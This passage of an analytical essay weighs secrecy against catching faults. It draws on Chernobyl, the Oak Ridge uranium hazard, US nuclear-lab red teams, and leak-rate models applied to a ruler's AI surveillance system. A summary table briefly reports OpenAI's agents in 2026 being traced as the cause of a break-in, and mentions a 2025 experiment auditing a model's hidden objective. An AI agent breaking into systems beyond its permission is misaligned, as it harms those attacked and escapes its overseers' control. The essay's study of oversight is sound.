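The IAEA's advisers ended with a list of nine broader problems, which does not include secrecy. The closest item is poor exchange of safety information among operators and between operators and designers. This can happen because someone hides the information, or because nobody bothers to send or read it. The advisers did not assign percentages of blame.

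Secrecy is most plausible as an explanation for what happened after the Leningrad accident. Officials gave a harmless cause while experts were discussing a more serious one, and staff at other plants lost their best chance to learn from the accident. The omission in Vienna also looks deliberate, since reports to the government had described design defects by early June, but it came too late to affect the Chernobyl accident. The designers did not keep the rod effect secret from the plants, since they wrote to four directors about it.

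The designers' standing made it hard for anyone to challenge them. In July 1986 a Politburo member asked G. A. Shasharin, a deputy minister of power, whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable. "Yes, but you will not find it in the papers," he replied, according to the *Minutes of CC CPSU Politburo Session (Anatoly S. Chernyaev notes)* (Pikhoia, 1986). He said there had been great resistance, including from Anatoly Aleksandrov and the Academy of Sciences. Aleksandrov, the director of the Kurchatov Institute, had chaired two meetings in June on the causes of the accident. The meetings attributed it entirely to the operators and paid little attention to calculations that pointed to the reactor's design.

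Shasharin was defending himself, so his claim to have known all along deserves some caution. But in late May he and other experts had submitted a report that blamed the rods and the steam effect as well as the operators. In July the Politburo dismissed him and three other officials, including the head of the nuclear safety committee and a deputy director of the design institute, for errors leading to the accident (*‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, a news report from the time, on Papers Past). Nothing suggests that it dismissed him for his diagnosis, but the ministry still lost someone who had understood the defect.

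The committee that supervised nuclear safety was also too weak to challenge the designers. Until 1984 it was part of the ministry that had designed the reactor.

Production pressure affected the design as well as the test. The designers tried to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel, which made the steam effect stronger. They also avoided sudden full shutdowns in most emergencies, because RBMK plants supplied a large share of the power on their grids. Bonuses and penalties encouraged the staff to put output first. Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had worked at Chernobyl, wrote about overbearing pressure from above and the designers' own oversights.

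Inattention was probably the main reason the problem with the rods went unfixed. People had measured the effect, described it and proposed remedies, but many believed the conditions that made it dangerous would never occur. The designers never calculated how bad it could get. A specialist at the Kurchatov Institute later wrote that the power ministry had also failed to investigate repeated odd alarms after emergency shutdowns at working plants. Someone could have investigated the alarms without revealing any secrets.

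These causes also made each other worse. A director who knew the truth about Leningrad might have been more alarmed by Cherkashov's letter, and a stronger regulator might have asked what became of the letter's proposals.

### Knowing without being able to act

By 1984 people in at least two institutes and four power stations knew about the defect, so having more informed people would not have been enough by itself. At Chernobyl the knowledge started near the top and never reached the control room, whereas OpenAI's warnings in 2026 never reached the leaders who could have put them together.

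Many of the people who knew could do little about it. Under Soviet rules, a plant could not make important decisions about its reactor without clearance from the design institute, the Kurchatov Institute and others, though those institutes bore no responsibility for the results. A plant director who wanted different rods could only ask the people who had already promised to change them. He could have explained the danger to his operators, but the letter gave him little reason to think it was urgent.

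So it matters who is informed. Telling the few operators on each shift would probably have done more good than sending the letter to another hundred physicists. In the head of state's case, the people who most need to know about the 50-name limit are the analysts who use the system every day. To tell them why the limit exists, he would have to reveal how to make the system stop reading police reports, which a plotter could use.

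## Secrecy and second opinions in American nuclear weapons work

During the Second World War, the US Army faced much the same choice as a ruler whose analysts don't know the reason for a rule. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were going to handle enriched uranium in a way that could have killed them. To make them safe, somebody had to explain some of the physics of the atomic bomb, which the Army had kept secret from them. A colonel decided in five minutes that they should be told.

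American officials later set up permanent ways to get second opinions on nuclear weapons without publishing anything. Their programme is the best evidence on whether people can still judge independently under strict secrecy, because it did badly at first and better later.

### The hazard at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and strictly limited what staff knew to what their own jobs required. Staff at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which can explode, from the much more common uranium-238. Physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people below them did not know what the work was for.

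The story of what went wrong comes from *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk Richard Feynman gave about thirty years later. During the war, he was a young physicist leading a small group at Los Alamos. In *Groves and the Scientists*, the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) points out that histories of the project have emphasized the scientists, while Groves saw their work as one of many critical parts. Feynman also tells his story from a scientist's point of view, partly for laughs, and the officers in it might have remembered it differently.

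Physicists discovered the danger of an explosion at Oak Ridge by accident. Staff there kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples despite instructions from Los Alamos, so Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, said he would have to go and watch them. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted. At the plant, he saw people wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would. When he asked, "Won't it explode?", they were completely surprised.

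Army officers had considered the risk. They knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Feynman gives rough figures of 20 kilograms for a bomb and about a hundredth as much in water, so a few hundred grams would be dangerous. He says the plant would have blown up, but he also describes a reaction that would have killed the people nearby with radiation, which seems more likely.

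People in the project had all the knowledge needed to recognize the danger, but no one person had all of it. The officers who thought the plant was safe did not know about the effect of water. The physicists who knew about it had not seen the plant, and the workers who moved the containers did not know that uranium could explode. Segrè might never have gone to Oak Ridge if the staff there had been better at measuring uranium.

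Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked Segrè to note every place at Oak Ridge where uranium would collect, while two groups calculated how much could safely come together. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found more danger than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but had missed a second stack on the other side of the wall. The remedies were fairly simple, since the staff could add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keep the boxes further apart.

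The colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules and leave out the physics. Feynman answered that nobody could obey a set of rules without understanding how it worked. Oppenheimer had also told him to say, if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel gave way.

Feynman then explained how neutrons behave, why water makes them more effective and what absorbs them. Physicists at Los Alamos considered this elementary. He doesn't mention explaining how to set off a bomb, and the staff didn't need to know that.

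Once they understood the danger, the staff set up small groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. A few months later, two engineers showed Feynman the blueprints for a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. Feynman couldn't read blueprints and was embarrassed to ask what one of the symbols meant, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real fault in the design. Feynman had picked the valve by luck, but the engineers could work out the answer because somebody had told them why a build-up mattered.

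### Open discussion and a spy at Los Alamos

Physicists inside the fence at Los Alamos could argue about almost anything, but not all of them did. Niels Bohr asked to try out his ideas on Feynman before meeting the senior staff, because the other physicists revered Bohr and only Feynman would tell him that an idea was crazy.

At Los Alamos, a group of young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for, and they then solved nine problems in three months. They also invented a way to correct an error without starting the calculation over. Two other changes probably also helped them work nine times as fast. Feynman had just replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group had learned to run several problems at once.

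This openness was a serious security risk. Feynman once borrowed a car from his friend Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the same dormitory, and learned later that Fuchs had been using it to carry secrets to Santa Fe for the Soviet Union. A spy in a group that shares its ideas can pass on much more than one who knows only his own task, so Groves had good reason to want compartments. But compartments didn't keep out every spy. Another Soviet agent, George Koval, had a job at Oak Ridge checking for radiation. Kokotajlo points out that most members of Congress knew less about the project than the Soviet Union did.

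### Two laboratories with the same secrets

In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. During the Cold War its designers competed with those at Los Alamos. A third laboratory, Sandia, was responsible for the non-nuclear parts and had a separate branch to support each of the other two. Since Livermore's scientists are cleared to see weapon designs, they can review Los Alamos's work without anyone outside the programme learning of it. They also have a professional reason to look for mistakes.

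Nuclear tests settled many of the arguments until the United States stopped testing in 1992. The two laboratories have since relied heavily on computer simulations. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) that the laboratories used different programs and different models of how plutonium behaves. When two teams with different assumptions reached similar results, both tended to trust them. When the results differed, the teams looked for the reason, and they resolved some long-standing disagreements about plutonium this way.

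The laboratories also compare the margin for each critical part of a weapon with the uncertainty in their calculations. Suppose a part has to reach 100 units to work and normally reaches 120, a margin of 20. An uncertainty of 5 units would be acceptable, but 25 would not. If both laboratories used the same model, they could both put the uncertainty at 5 when it was really 25. Some observers told the National Academies that they feared both laboratories could miss the same error, because staff now move between the laboratories and officials encourage them to share programs.

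### How the annual assessment works

Every year the laboratories have to report whether the weapons are still safe and reliable. President Clinton began this in 1995, and Congress later made it law. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describes a process that takes about 14 months. Under the law now in force, in the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, the main steps are these:

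1. Staff pick weapons from the stockpile at random, take them apart, test them and investigate anything that looks wrong.
2. The laboratories responsible for each type of weapon write a technical report on it. Staff at the other laboratories comment on the drafts.
3. A "red team", a group whose job is to challenge the report, reviews it. The team must include experts from both of the other laboratories.
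4. By December 1 each laboratory director writes a separate assessment, which must discuss what the red team found and say whether any question needs a nuclear test to settle it. The commander of the country's nuclear forces also writes one.
5. By February 1 the Secretaries of Energy and Defense send these reports to the president. They can add comments, but they have to pass on the reports "without change".
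6. By March 15 the president forwards everything to Congress. If he doesn't, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees by March 30.

All the reports stay classified. Officials told GAO that if a problem required a nuclear test, they would notify the president and Congress at once rather than wait for the next reporting cycle.

Since about 2010, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore have also each had a team from the other laboratory assess their weapons using its own models. In an article published by Los Alamos, its director describes hearing in one summer from the laboratory's own staff, the red team and Livermore's teams. A director who hears from all three can notice when they disagree, even if he or she can't check every calculation.

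According to GAO, red team members could interview employees without telling managers beforehand, whereas the outside assessors at OpenAI have a list of approved employees to interview. Some red team members were retired, so they didn't have to worry about promotion. But the teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments. The law also lets officials set up a stronger kind of team from the rival laboratory, with access to all the test data and permission to run its own experiments, but does not require them to do so.

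Directors also have some influence over what reviewers look at. When Livermore assesses a Los Alamos weapon, the Los Alamos director specifies the issues, much as OpenAI set the questions for its outside investigators. The findings go privately to the director, which probably makes the reviewers more candid. In an earlier competition to design a new warhead, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting of officials. The criticism improved both designs but caused resentment that remained years later, according to the National Academies.

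### Faults that outsiders found or forced into the open

Reviewers at Sandia once missed a mathematical error in a safety signal, part of the system that arms and fires a weapon. A British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems found it, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the danger. The case illustrates what an outsider can add. Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other, but Sandia has no full counterpart in the United States, and its reviews of individual components only occasionally included outside experts.

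The National Academies give another example. A reviewer who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both laboratories adopted it. In each example, the useful reviewer had a different background from the laboratory's own staff.

An older safety problem took much longer to deal with. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, wrote that the military should modify or retire seven types of air-delivered weapon for safety reasons. Engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to simulate accidents, then mounted them on a board to show officials. According to a history by William Stevens, who had worked on weapons safety at Sandia, some defence officials took this as an attack on their management and were furious. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions". According to the National Security Archive,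 which obtained the history and published it in 2022, the dispute ended after Senator John Glenn took an interest, Sandia directors testified before Congress, and the *Washington Post* exposed the issue. By the end of 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently stopped the Air Force from loading one of the disputed weapons, a short-range missile called the SRAM, on bombers on alert in peacetime.

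That was 16 years after Fowler's letter. The engineers at Sandia had understood the problem without having to steal any documents, and had reported it to officials with authority over the weapons. Those officials acted only when a body they could not overrule forced them to, with help from a newspaper.

Congress also asked outsiders to look at the weapons. *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, describes a panel of three senior physicists whom the House Armed Services Committee appointed in 1990. The panel hinted in its published report that some warheads were not "one-point safe". A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental explosion starting at any one point in its chemical explosive has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear blast bigger than four pounds of TNT. New supercomputer calculations had apparently revealed the problem. In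 *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder identified three types of nuclear artillery shell that did not fully meet the safety requirements. He understood that technicians had already made them safe.

The laboratories themselves had raised the alarm about the shells and the SRAM, but the panel gave Congress an assessment that did not come from them. This mattered because, as von Hippel explains, the laboratories were then using safety as their leading argument against a ban on nuclear testing. Even rival laboratories may agree that their work should continue. Kidder, who worked at Livermore but wrote in his own name, told Congress that the existing weapons needed no significant increase in testing, suggesting a smaller safety problem than his employer would have liked.

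It is hard to measure how well the whole system works, because the laboratories supplied most of the examples of success and, without nuclear tests, nobody has a complete list of the faults they missed. The National Academies also heard that the laboratories' customers, the Air Force and Navy, had not made some of the changes that reviews recommended, perhaps because of cost. But the evidence is enough to show that secrecy does not always prevent serious criticism. Laboratory staff constantly criticise each other's work, and each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year.

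### Does secrecy make technical judgment worse?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought secrecy would eventually ruin a technical programme. In his essay *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which somebody powerful wants to keep. In open science, critics can argue against a cherished error in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project they cannot call on outside experts, so the side with more political power usually wins. He also thought secrecy protects waste and corruption, which get worse over the years.

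He accepted that secrecy could work well in an emergency, because people recruited from open institutions bring their habits with them. Feynman fits this description. He had learned to argue about physics at Princeton and kept doing so at Los Alamos. The SRAM dispute also fits, since the officials who delayed had managed the weapons they were now told were unsafe.

The evidence for a steady decline is much weaker. Kantrowitz gave few examples, and private companies develop many successful products in secret. Los Alamos has worked in secret for more than eighty years and still has people whose job is to challenge its conclusions. This may be because Congress has kept some control over the lab. If so, Kantrowitz was right that secrecy leads to decline when nobody outside can interfere.

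Joseph and Poznansky (2024) make a case for secrecy in *Secret Innovation*. Intelligence and defence agencies have produced inventions as radical as the spy satellite, even though their staff often can't share ideas with colleagues. Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy made this possible by changing who takes the blame for a risky experiment.

Suppose a researcher has an idea with a 10% chance of success, and success would be worth 80 points each to the researcher and the manager. The idea then has an expected value of 8 points for each of them. If the manager openly approves a trial, the political damage is 10 points for the manager and 2 for the researcher, so the manager refuses. If the researcher runs the trial secretly, the manager can plead ignorance, and the damage might be 5 points for the manager and 7 for the researcher. The total damage is still 12 points, but now both expect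 to gain. The manager would rather not find out, even if checking took no effort, because a manager who knew would have to stop the trial or take the blame.

Joseph and Poznansky use this mechanism to explain the CIA's work on both CORONA, the first American spy satellite, and MKULTRA, the agency's attempt to learn mind control. Secrecy let both projects get past the stage at which a cautious manager would have refused them, so it can protect shameful experiments as well as good ideas.

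Both arguments can be right, since inventing something and correcting it are different tasks. In principle, an engineer could use secrecy to check the head of state's security system without permission, and report the results only if they showed that it ignored police reports. But a ruler who treats unauthorised checks as treason raises what the engineer stands to lose from 7 points to perhaps 50, and no sensible engineer would then run the check. The manager would still not want to know, since an official who had recommended the system would have a strong reason to avoid learning that it was faulty, and secrecy would give him an excuse.

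### What made secret review work

Four conditions seem to explain most of the American success:

- **Full access.** Reviewers could see the designs and test data, and some of them could question staff without warning.
- **Separate careers.** A Livermore scientist who embarrassed Los Alamos still had a job at Livermore. Retired reviewers had no job to lose.
- **A legal duty.** Somebody had to ask for criticism each year and pass on the answer unaltered, whether or not the leadership wanted it.
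- **Protection from dismissal.** The people whose work the reviewers criticised could not easily get rid of them.

Protection for people who disagreed was never complete. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings on his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The law requiring an annual assessment of the nuclear stockpile does not protect anybody's job. But Stevens had clashed with senior officials over safety for years, and when he retired from Sandia in 1985, the Energy Department gave him an award.

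Stevens wanted experts to see more and weapon handlers to see less. Around 1961 he recommended giving soldiers less detailed manuals, because he feared that a disloyal one could learn from them how to set off a weapon. He later wrote a shortened version of his history so that more weapons specialists could read it, but the Energy Department classified it as secret.

### What a ruler could promise

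A ruler could immediately give a second team full access to the security system's records, the intercepted messages and the police reports. This would increase the risk of leaks, since he might have 18 people to fear instead of nine. He could also withdraw the access as easily as he gave it, but the reviewers would know whether they had it, so he could not easily pretend that they did.

A head of state could probably keep separate careers too, because rivalry among subordinates also protects him from them. The Soviet Union did something similar when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory in the Urals in 1955. A head of state could have two teams build separate systems from different models and compare their lists each month. If only one system named the colonel, he would know that at least one of them was wrong, without understanding how either worked. He would still need people who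 could explain the difference to find out which one was wrong. The two teams might also learn that accusing each other of treason was safer than pointing out each other's technical errors.

A ruler would find it harder to create a binding legal duty. He could decree that his officials must pass on the reviewers' report by February 1 without altering it. In the United States, a president who withholds the report knows that the directors will brief Congress anyway. But a ruler with no legislature like Congress could cancel the decree in January, and his officials would know that when they decided how much to put in writing.

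Protection from dismissal is the condition a ruler is least able to offer. If he can dismiss anyone, reviewers can rely on his promise not to dismiss them only while he has an interest in keeping it. A secure ruler might keep it for years, since he has less to fear from an able critic and wants later reviewers to speak up. But reviewers would need the protection most during a coup scare, when he would be most tempted to break his word. The scientists in Novosibirsk were imprisoned even though they had official clearance for their papers.

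The ruler could get around this by using experts from an allied country, who could deliver bad news and then go home, where their own government would still employ them. The British reviewer who found Sandia's error was in roughly this position. But the United States and Britain had shared nuclear secrets for decades, and few autocrats trust an ally that much. The ally's experts would have to read the list of officers he suspected, and they might know some of them.

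## How leak risk and missed warnings change with the number of people who know

At OpenAI, Natanz and Chernobyl, someone saw at least part of the problem before anyone fixed it. Different things stopped the warning in each case.

| Case | Who saw the fault | Step that failed | Who finally found it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | One team in May, responders in June and July | Understanding it and reporting the pattern to leaders | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI's staff traced it to their agents | Access: nobody had all the clues |
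| Hidden-objective experiment, 2025 | Three of the four teams | Seeing it, for the fourth team | The three teams with more access | Access |
| Novosibirsk, 2023 | Institute staff, who warned about the effect of the arrests | Reaching someone who would act | The staff themselves | Rank |
| NSA, 2012 | An administrator who asked why Snowden's drive was so full | Understanding it | The public, when newspapers printed the documents | None of the four: Snowden's answer was plausible |
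| Natanz, 2007–2010 | Operators, who saw centrifuges break but not why | Seeing the evidence | Anti-virus specialists in Belarus, then other researchers | Access: the screens were false |
| Chernobyl, 1983–1986 | Designers and physicists | Understanding how serious it was and telling the operators | Engineers measured it in 1983, but nobody fixed it in time | Rank and access |
| Oak Ridge, Second World War | Nobody at the plant | Understanding it | Segrè, on a visit from Los Alamos | Access |
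| SRAM missile, 1974–1990 | Engineers at Sandia | Reaching someone who would act | The engineers, though it took Congress and the press to force a change | Rank |

Lack of access was a cause of five of these eight failed warnings, and low rank was a cause of three. None failed mainly because too few people knew. OpenAI had plenty of able staff, and extra operators at Natanz would have seen the same false readings. Informing more people solved the problem at Oak Ridge, but it would have done little at Sandia, where the engineers lacked authority.

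Fear was not the main cause of any of the eight problems either, but this is weak evidence that fear does little harm, because employees who are too frightened to speak leave no record of what they noticed. All eight problems also came to light eventually, and if small groups are bad at finding faults, many of their failures will never have become public.

### A simple model

The number of people who know should matter most when one person could catch a fault alone. Suppose n people know about a ruler's AI system, and each has the same chance, s, of catching a particular fault and reporting it effectively, which means getting through all four steps. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of them does this is (1 − s)^n. If each person also has an independent chance q of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

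The inputs below are illustrative. Each person catches one fault in 20 (s = 0.05), and one person in 500 leaks each year (q = 0.002). The last two columns show the results if fear reduces s to 0.01, or if everyone in the group misses the same fifth of all faults.

| People who know | Leak within a year | All miss the fault | All miss it, if afraid | All miss it, with a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
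| 3 | 0.6% | 85.7% | 97.0% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 59.9% | 90.4% | 67.9% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 60.5% | 26.2% |
| 200 | 33.0% | Under 0.01% | 13.4% | 20.0% |

A ruler who reduces the number of people who know about his AI systems from 50 to 10 cuts his leak risk from 9.5% to 2.0% and raises the chance of a missed fault from 7.7% to about 60%. If 100 rulers did this and each had one fault that year, they would have seven or eight fewer leaks and miss about 52 more faults.

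Going from 200 people to 50 is a much better trade-off. The leak risk falls by more than 23 percentage points, while the chance that everyone misses a fault rises by less than eight. Each extra person adds nearly the same amount to the leak risk, but the 200th can only help if the other 199 have all missed the fault. So under this model, a fair amount of secrecy makes sense, as long as the ruler doesn't make the group too small.

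It also assumes that people who no longer work on the system can't leak. That may be true of someone in a penal colony, but an engineer who has only lost her job still knows what she knew before. When the head of state dismissed four of the nine people who could check his list of plotters, the chance of missing a fault rose from 63% to 77%, but all nine could still talk to a newspaper, and the four he had dismissed now had a grievance.

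### Fear, shared blind spots and divided knowledge

A ruler can lose just as many warnings without dismissing anybody if staff are afraid to report faults. If fifty such people each have a 1% chance of catching and reporting a fault, it goes unreported 60.5% of the time, about as often as with ten unafraid people. The team may still look large and healthy on an organisation chart.

If c is the chance that a fault falls in a group's common blind spot, the chance of a miss is c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^n. With c = 0.2, no number of similar people can bring the chance of a miss below 20%. Adding ten more people of the same kind to a group of 50 reduces it from 26.2% to 23.7%. Adding ten people who don't share the blind spot instead reduces it to 15.7%, with the same increase in leak risk.

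The same formula applies to a group whose members all report to one official. If he bought the system and has a 20% chance of suppressing any criticism of it, 20% of warnings will fail no matter how many people send them. The warnings about the SRAM faced a similar obstacle.

Compartmentation can make missed warnings even more likely. Suppose half the people see only the AI system's records, half see only the police reports, and catching the fault takes a clue from each. Each person has a 5% chance of noticing the clue in the material they see. If the two halves may not talk, they always miss the fault. Even if everyone who notices a clue tells the other half, a group of 50 misses the fault 48% of the time, and a group of ten misses it 95% of the time.

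Compartmentation also limits what any one person can leak, and a ruler could keep much of that benefit while letting one or two trusted people see both halves. But only those people could then catch the fault, and if each has a 5% chance of spotting it (s = 0.05), two people would both miss it about 90% of the time.

### How many people would a ruler choose to tell?

Suppose n people understand the system, each with an independent chance q of leaking in a given year and an independent chance s of detecting a given fault. Let L be the ruler's loss from a leak and M his loss from an undetected fault. Assuming one fault a year, his expected yearly loss is L[1 − (1 − q)^n] + M(1 − s)^n. He can find the best n by comparing how much one more person would raise the expected loss from leaks with how much that person would lower the expected loss from undetected faults.

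If n people already know, the next person causes the first leak with probability q(1 − q)^n, since the others must all have kept quiet. That adds Lq(1 − q)^n to his expected loss. The same person is the only one to catch the fault with probability s(1 − s)^n, which saves him Ms(1 − s)^n. He should keep adding people while the saving is larger. The two are equal when

n = ln(Ms/Lq) ÷ ln[(1 − q)/(1 − s)],

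where ln is the natural logarithm.

If the ruler considers an undetected fault as bad as a leak (M = L), the formula gives 3.219 ÷ 0.0493, or about 65.3, so the 66th person is the last one worth telling. If he considers it only a tenth as bad, the formula gives 18.6, and he stops at 19. With 66 people, he has a 12.4% chance of a leak and a 3.4% chance of missing the fault. With 19, the chance of a leak falls to 3.7%, but the chance of missing the fault rises to 37.7%.

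A ruler may well set M too low, because he cannot see missed warnings. If a fault would actually harm him as much as a leak, choosing 19 people instead of 66 raises his expected loss from 0.16L to 0.41L. If he sets M below a twenty-fifth of L, his expected loss in the model is lowest when he tells nobody, and he will keep only the people he needs to run the system.

Frightening his staff can push the ruler in the same direction. Suppose he counts M at a tenth of L and frightens his staff until s falls to 0.01, but they leak as often as before. Each of them now adds more to his expected loss through leaks than they prevent through warnings, so the best number falls from 19 to zero. Excluding his experts would then be reasonable, because he has made them too little use to justify the risk.

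The ruler frightens his staff to stop leaks, and he may succeed. If fear cut both s and q to a fifth of their values, the best number of people would rise from 19 to about 95, with nearly the same risks as before. A ruler gains from fear only if it discourages leaks more than it discourages warnings. This is possible because a leaker usually knows he is breaking a rule, while someone reporting a fault may not think of it as dangerous. But the staff must be able to tell which kind of talking the ruler will punish, and the scientists in Novosibirsk could not.

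### How often do people leak?

The most widely quoted estimate of leak rates comes from David Robert Grimes's 2016 paper *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which examined how long a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer could have stayed secret. Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin was known to cure it; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

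He counted the people who might have known each secret and the years it lasted, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gave a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gave nearly the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave 245 in a million. The illustrative figure of 0.002 is about eight times the FBI rate and nearly 500 times the PRISM rate.

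The number of people who can share a secret at a given risk depends heavily on the assumed leak rate. Using the PRISM rate, Grimes calculated that 1,257 people could share a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At one leak per 500 people each year, only two people could.

Grimes chose numbers to make the leak rate low. He counted the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, though he thought far fewer did. If only 60 people had known, his method would give a rate of about 0.002. He also mentioned that just 28 FBI agents did the discredited hair analysis. If they were the only ones who knew, the rate would be about 0.0044.

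In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that this way of estimating a leak rate fails because three exposed secrets tell us little about secrets nobody has exposed, and because the three differ greatly. The Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals. Leaving out successful secrets makes the leak rate look too high, while counting the whole staff makes it look too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

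Hagen also reports an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that Snowden and the other two whistleblowers were not conspirators. The objection matters less to a ruler, who needs to know how often people with access will talk, whether or not they are conspirators.

Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the argument is weak when applied to small groups. A secret that only a few people ever need to know may last for decades. Grimes himself thought that conspiracies probably succeeded more because they were small than because their members were unusually discreet. This supports the ruler's instinct to tell fewer people, even if the actual leak rates are uncertain.

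### Removing people does not undo the risk

The original version of Grimes's paper seemed to give a ruler another reason to remove people. In one of its cases, half of 5,000 conspirators disappeared every ten years, and the chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell.

Grimes's original formula showed the total risk of a leak falling as people were removed, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. Within days, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had put a changing number of people into a formula that required a constant one. The reader compared the result to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula by adding up the risk over time. In the corrected version, removing people makes the total risk grow more slowly but never reduces it. His results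 for groups of constant size still stand.

Removing people may not reduce the risk of a leak. Grimes expected rapid removals to cause panic among those who remained, and suggested that each person's leak rate might rise as fast as the number of people fell. If the group halves and each remaining member becomes twice as likely to leak, the yearly risk stays about the same, but the ruler has lost people who could have warned him.

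Two of the three cases also suggest that ignoring warnings can cause leaks. Before Frederic Whitehurst exposed faults in the FBI's forensic tests, he wrote hundreds of letters about them to his superiors over about five years. Peter Buxtun first raised his concerns about Tuskegee with his managers, and went to the press because they did not take him seriously. The model treats s and q as separate, but a ruler who responds to warnings may have fewer leaks.

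### Conjecture's figures for thirty people

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, did a similar calculation for its own staff. Its published internal policy for information that could speed up the development of AGI is based on need-to-know because "trust does not scale". If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

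Conjecture gives no time period or evidence for these percentages and seems to have chosen them to make a point. The yearly leak rate would be 0.002, the same as the illustrative rate, if the 99% referred to five years, and 0.01 if it referred to one. The table shows how much the ruler's best number depends on the time period, with s still at 0.05.

| Leak rate per person per year | Leak among 50 people in a year | Best number if M = L | Best number if M is a tenth of L |
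|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 (Grimes, PRISM) | 0.02% | 184 | 139 |
| 0.000245 (Grimes, FBI) | 1.2% | 105 | 60 |
| 0.002 (illustrative) | 9.5% | 66 | 19 |
| 0.01 (Conjecture's 99%, if yearly) | 39.5% | 40 | Nobody |

Conjecture acknowledged a drawback of secrecy in its policy, which says that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot". A ruler could copy two of the policy's rules. The first gives one person, the coordinator, access to every secret project, so he can connect clues from different teams. Under the second, the company immediately dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, but it encourages staff to report their mistakes quickly and promises not to fire people for raising concerns in good faith, unless what they have shared is particularly egregious. This makes it fairly clear to staff which kind of talking is dangerous. However, the coordinator also leads the company, so the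 arrangement would do little about a fault he preferred to ignore.

### When more watchers make things worse

The model assumes that an extra person never makes the others less careful. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned this kind of assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Sagan warned that adding them could make the plants less secure.

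One reason is that any new guard might be working for the terrorists. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* illustrates this with aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first stops, but each extra engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. According to a database cited in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

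The equivalent for the ruler is an engineer who tampers with the AI system. If each person had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and tampering did as much harm as an undetected fault, the best number of people for him to inform when M = L would fall from 66 to 57. This modest drop would be smaller still if most of them could only inspect the system.

Sagan's point about shirking is more damaging to the model. People make less effort when they think someone else will deal with a problem. They may also assume that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks worried. Psychologists have documented both effects in bystanders at emergencies. *Redundancy and Reliability* uses an economic model and finds that adding backup can make a system less reliable, because team members rely on each other's work.

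In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together would stop 84% of attacks, but five would stop only 56% and six would stop none. The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that this decline depends on subtracting a fixed amount each time. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, protection rises quickly to almost 100% and stays there even as many more guards are added.

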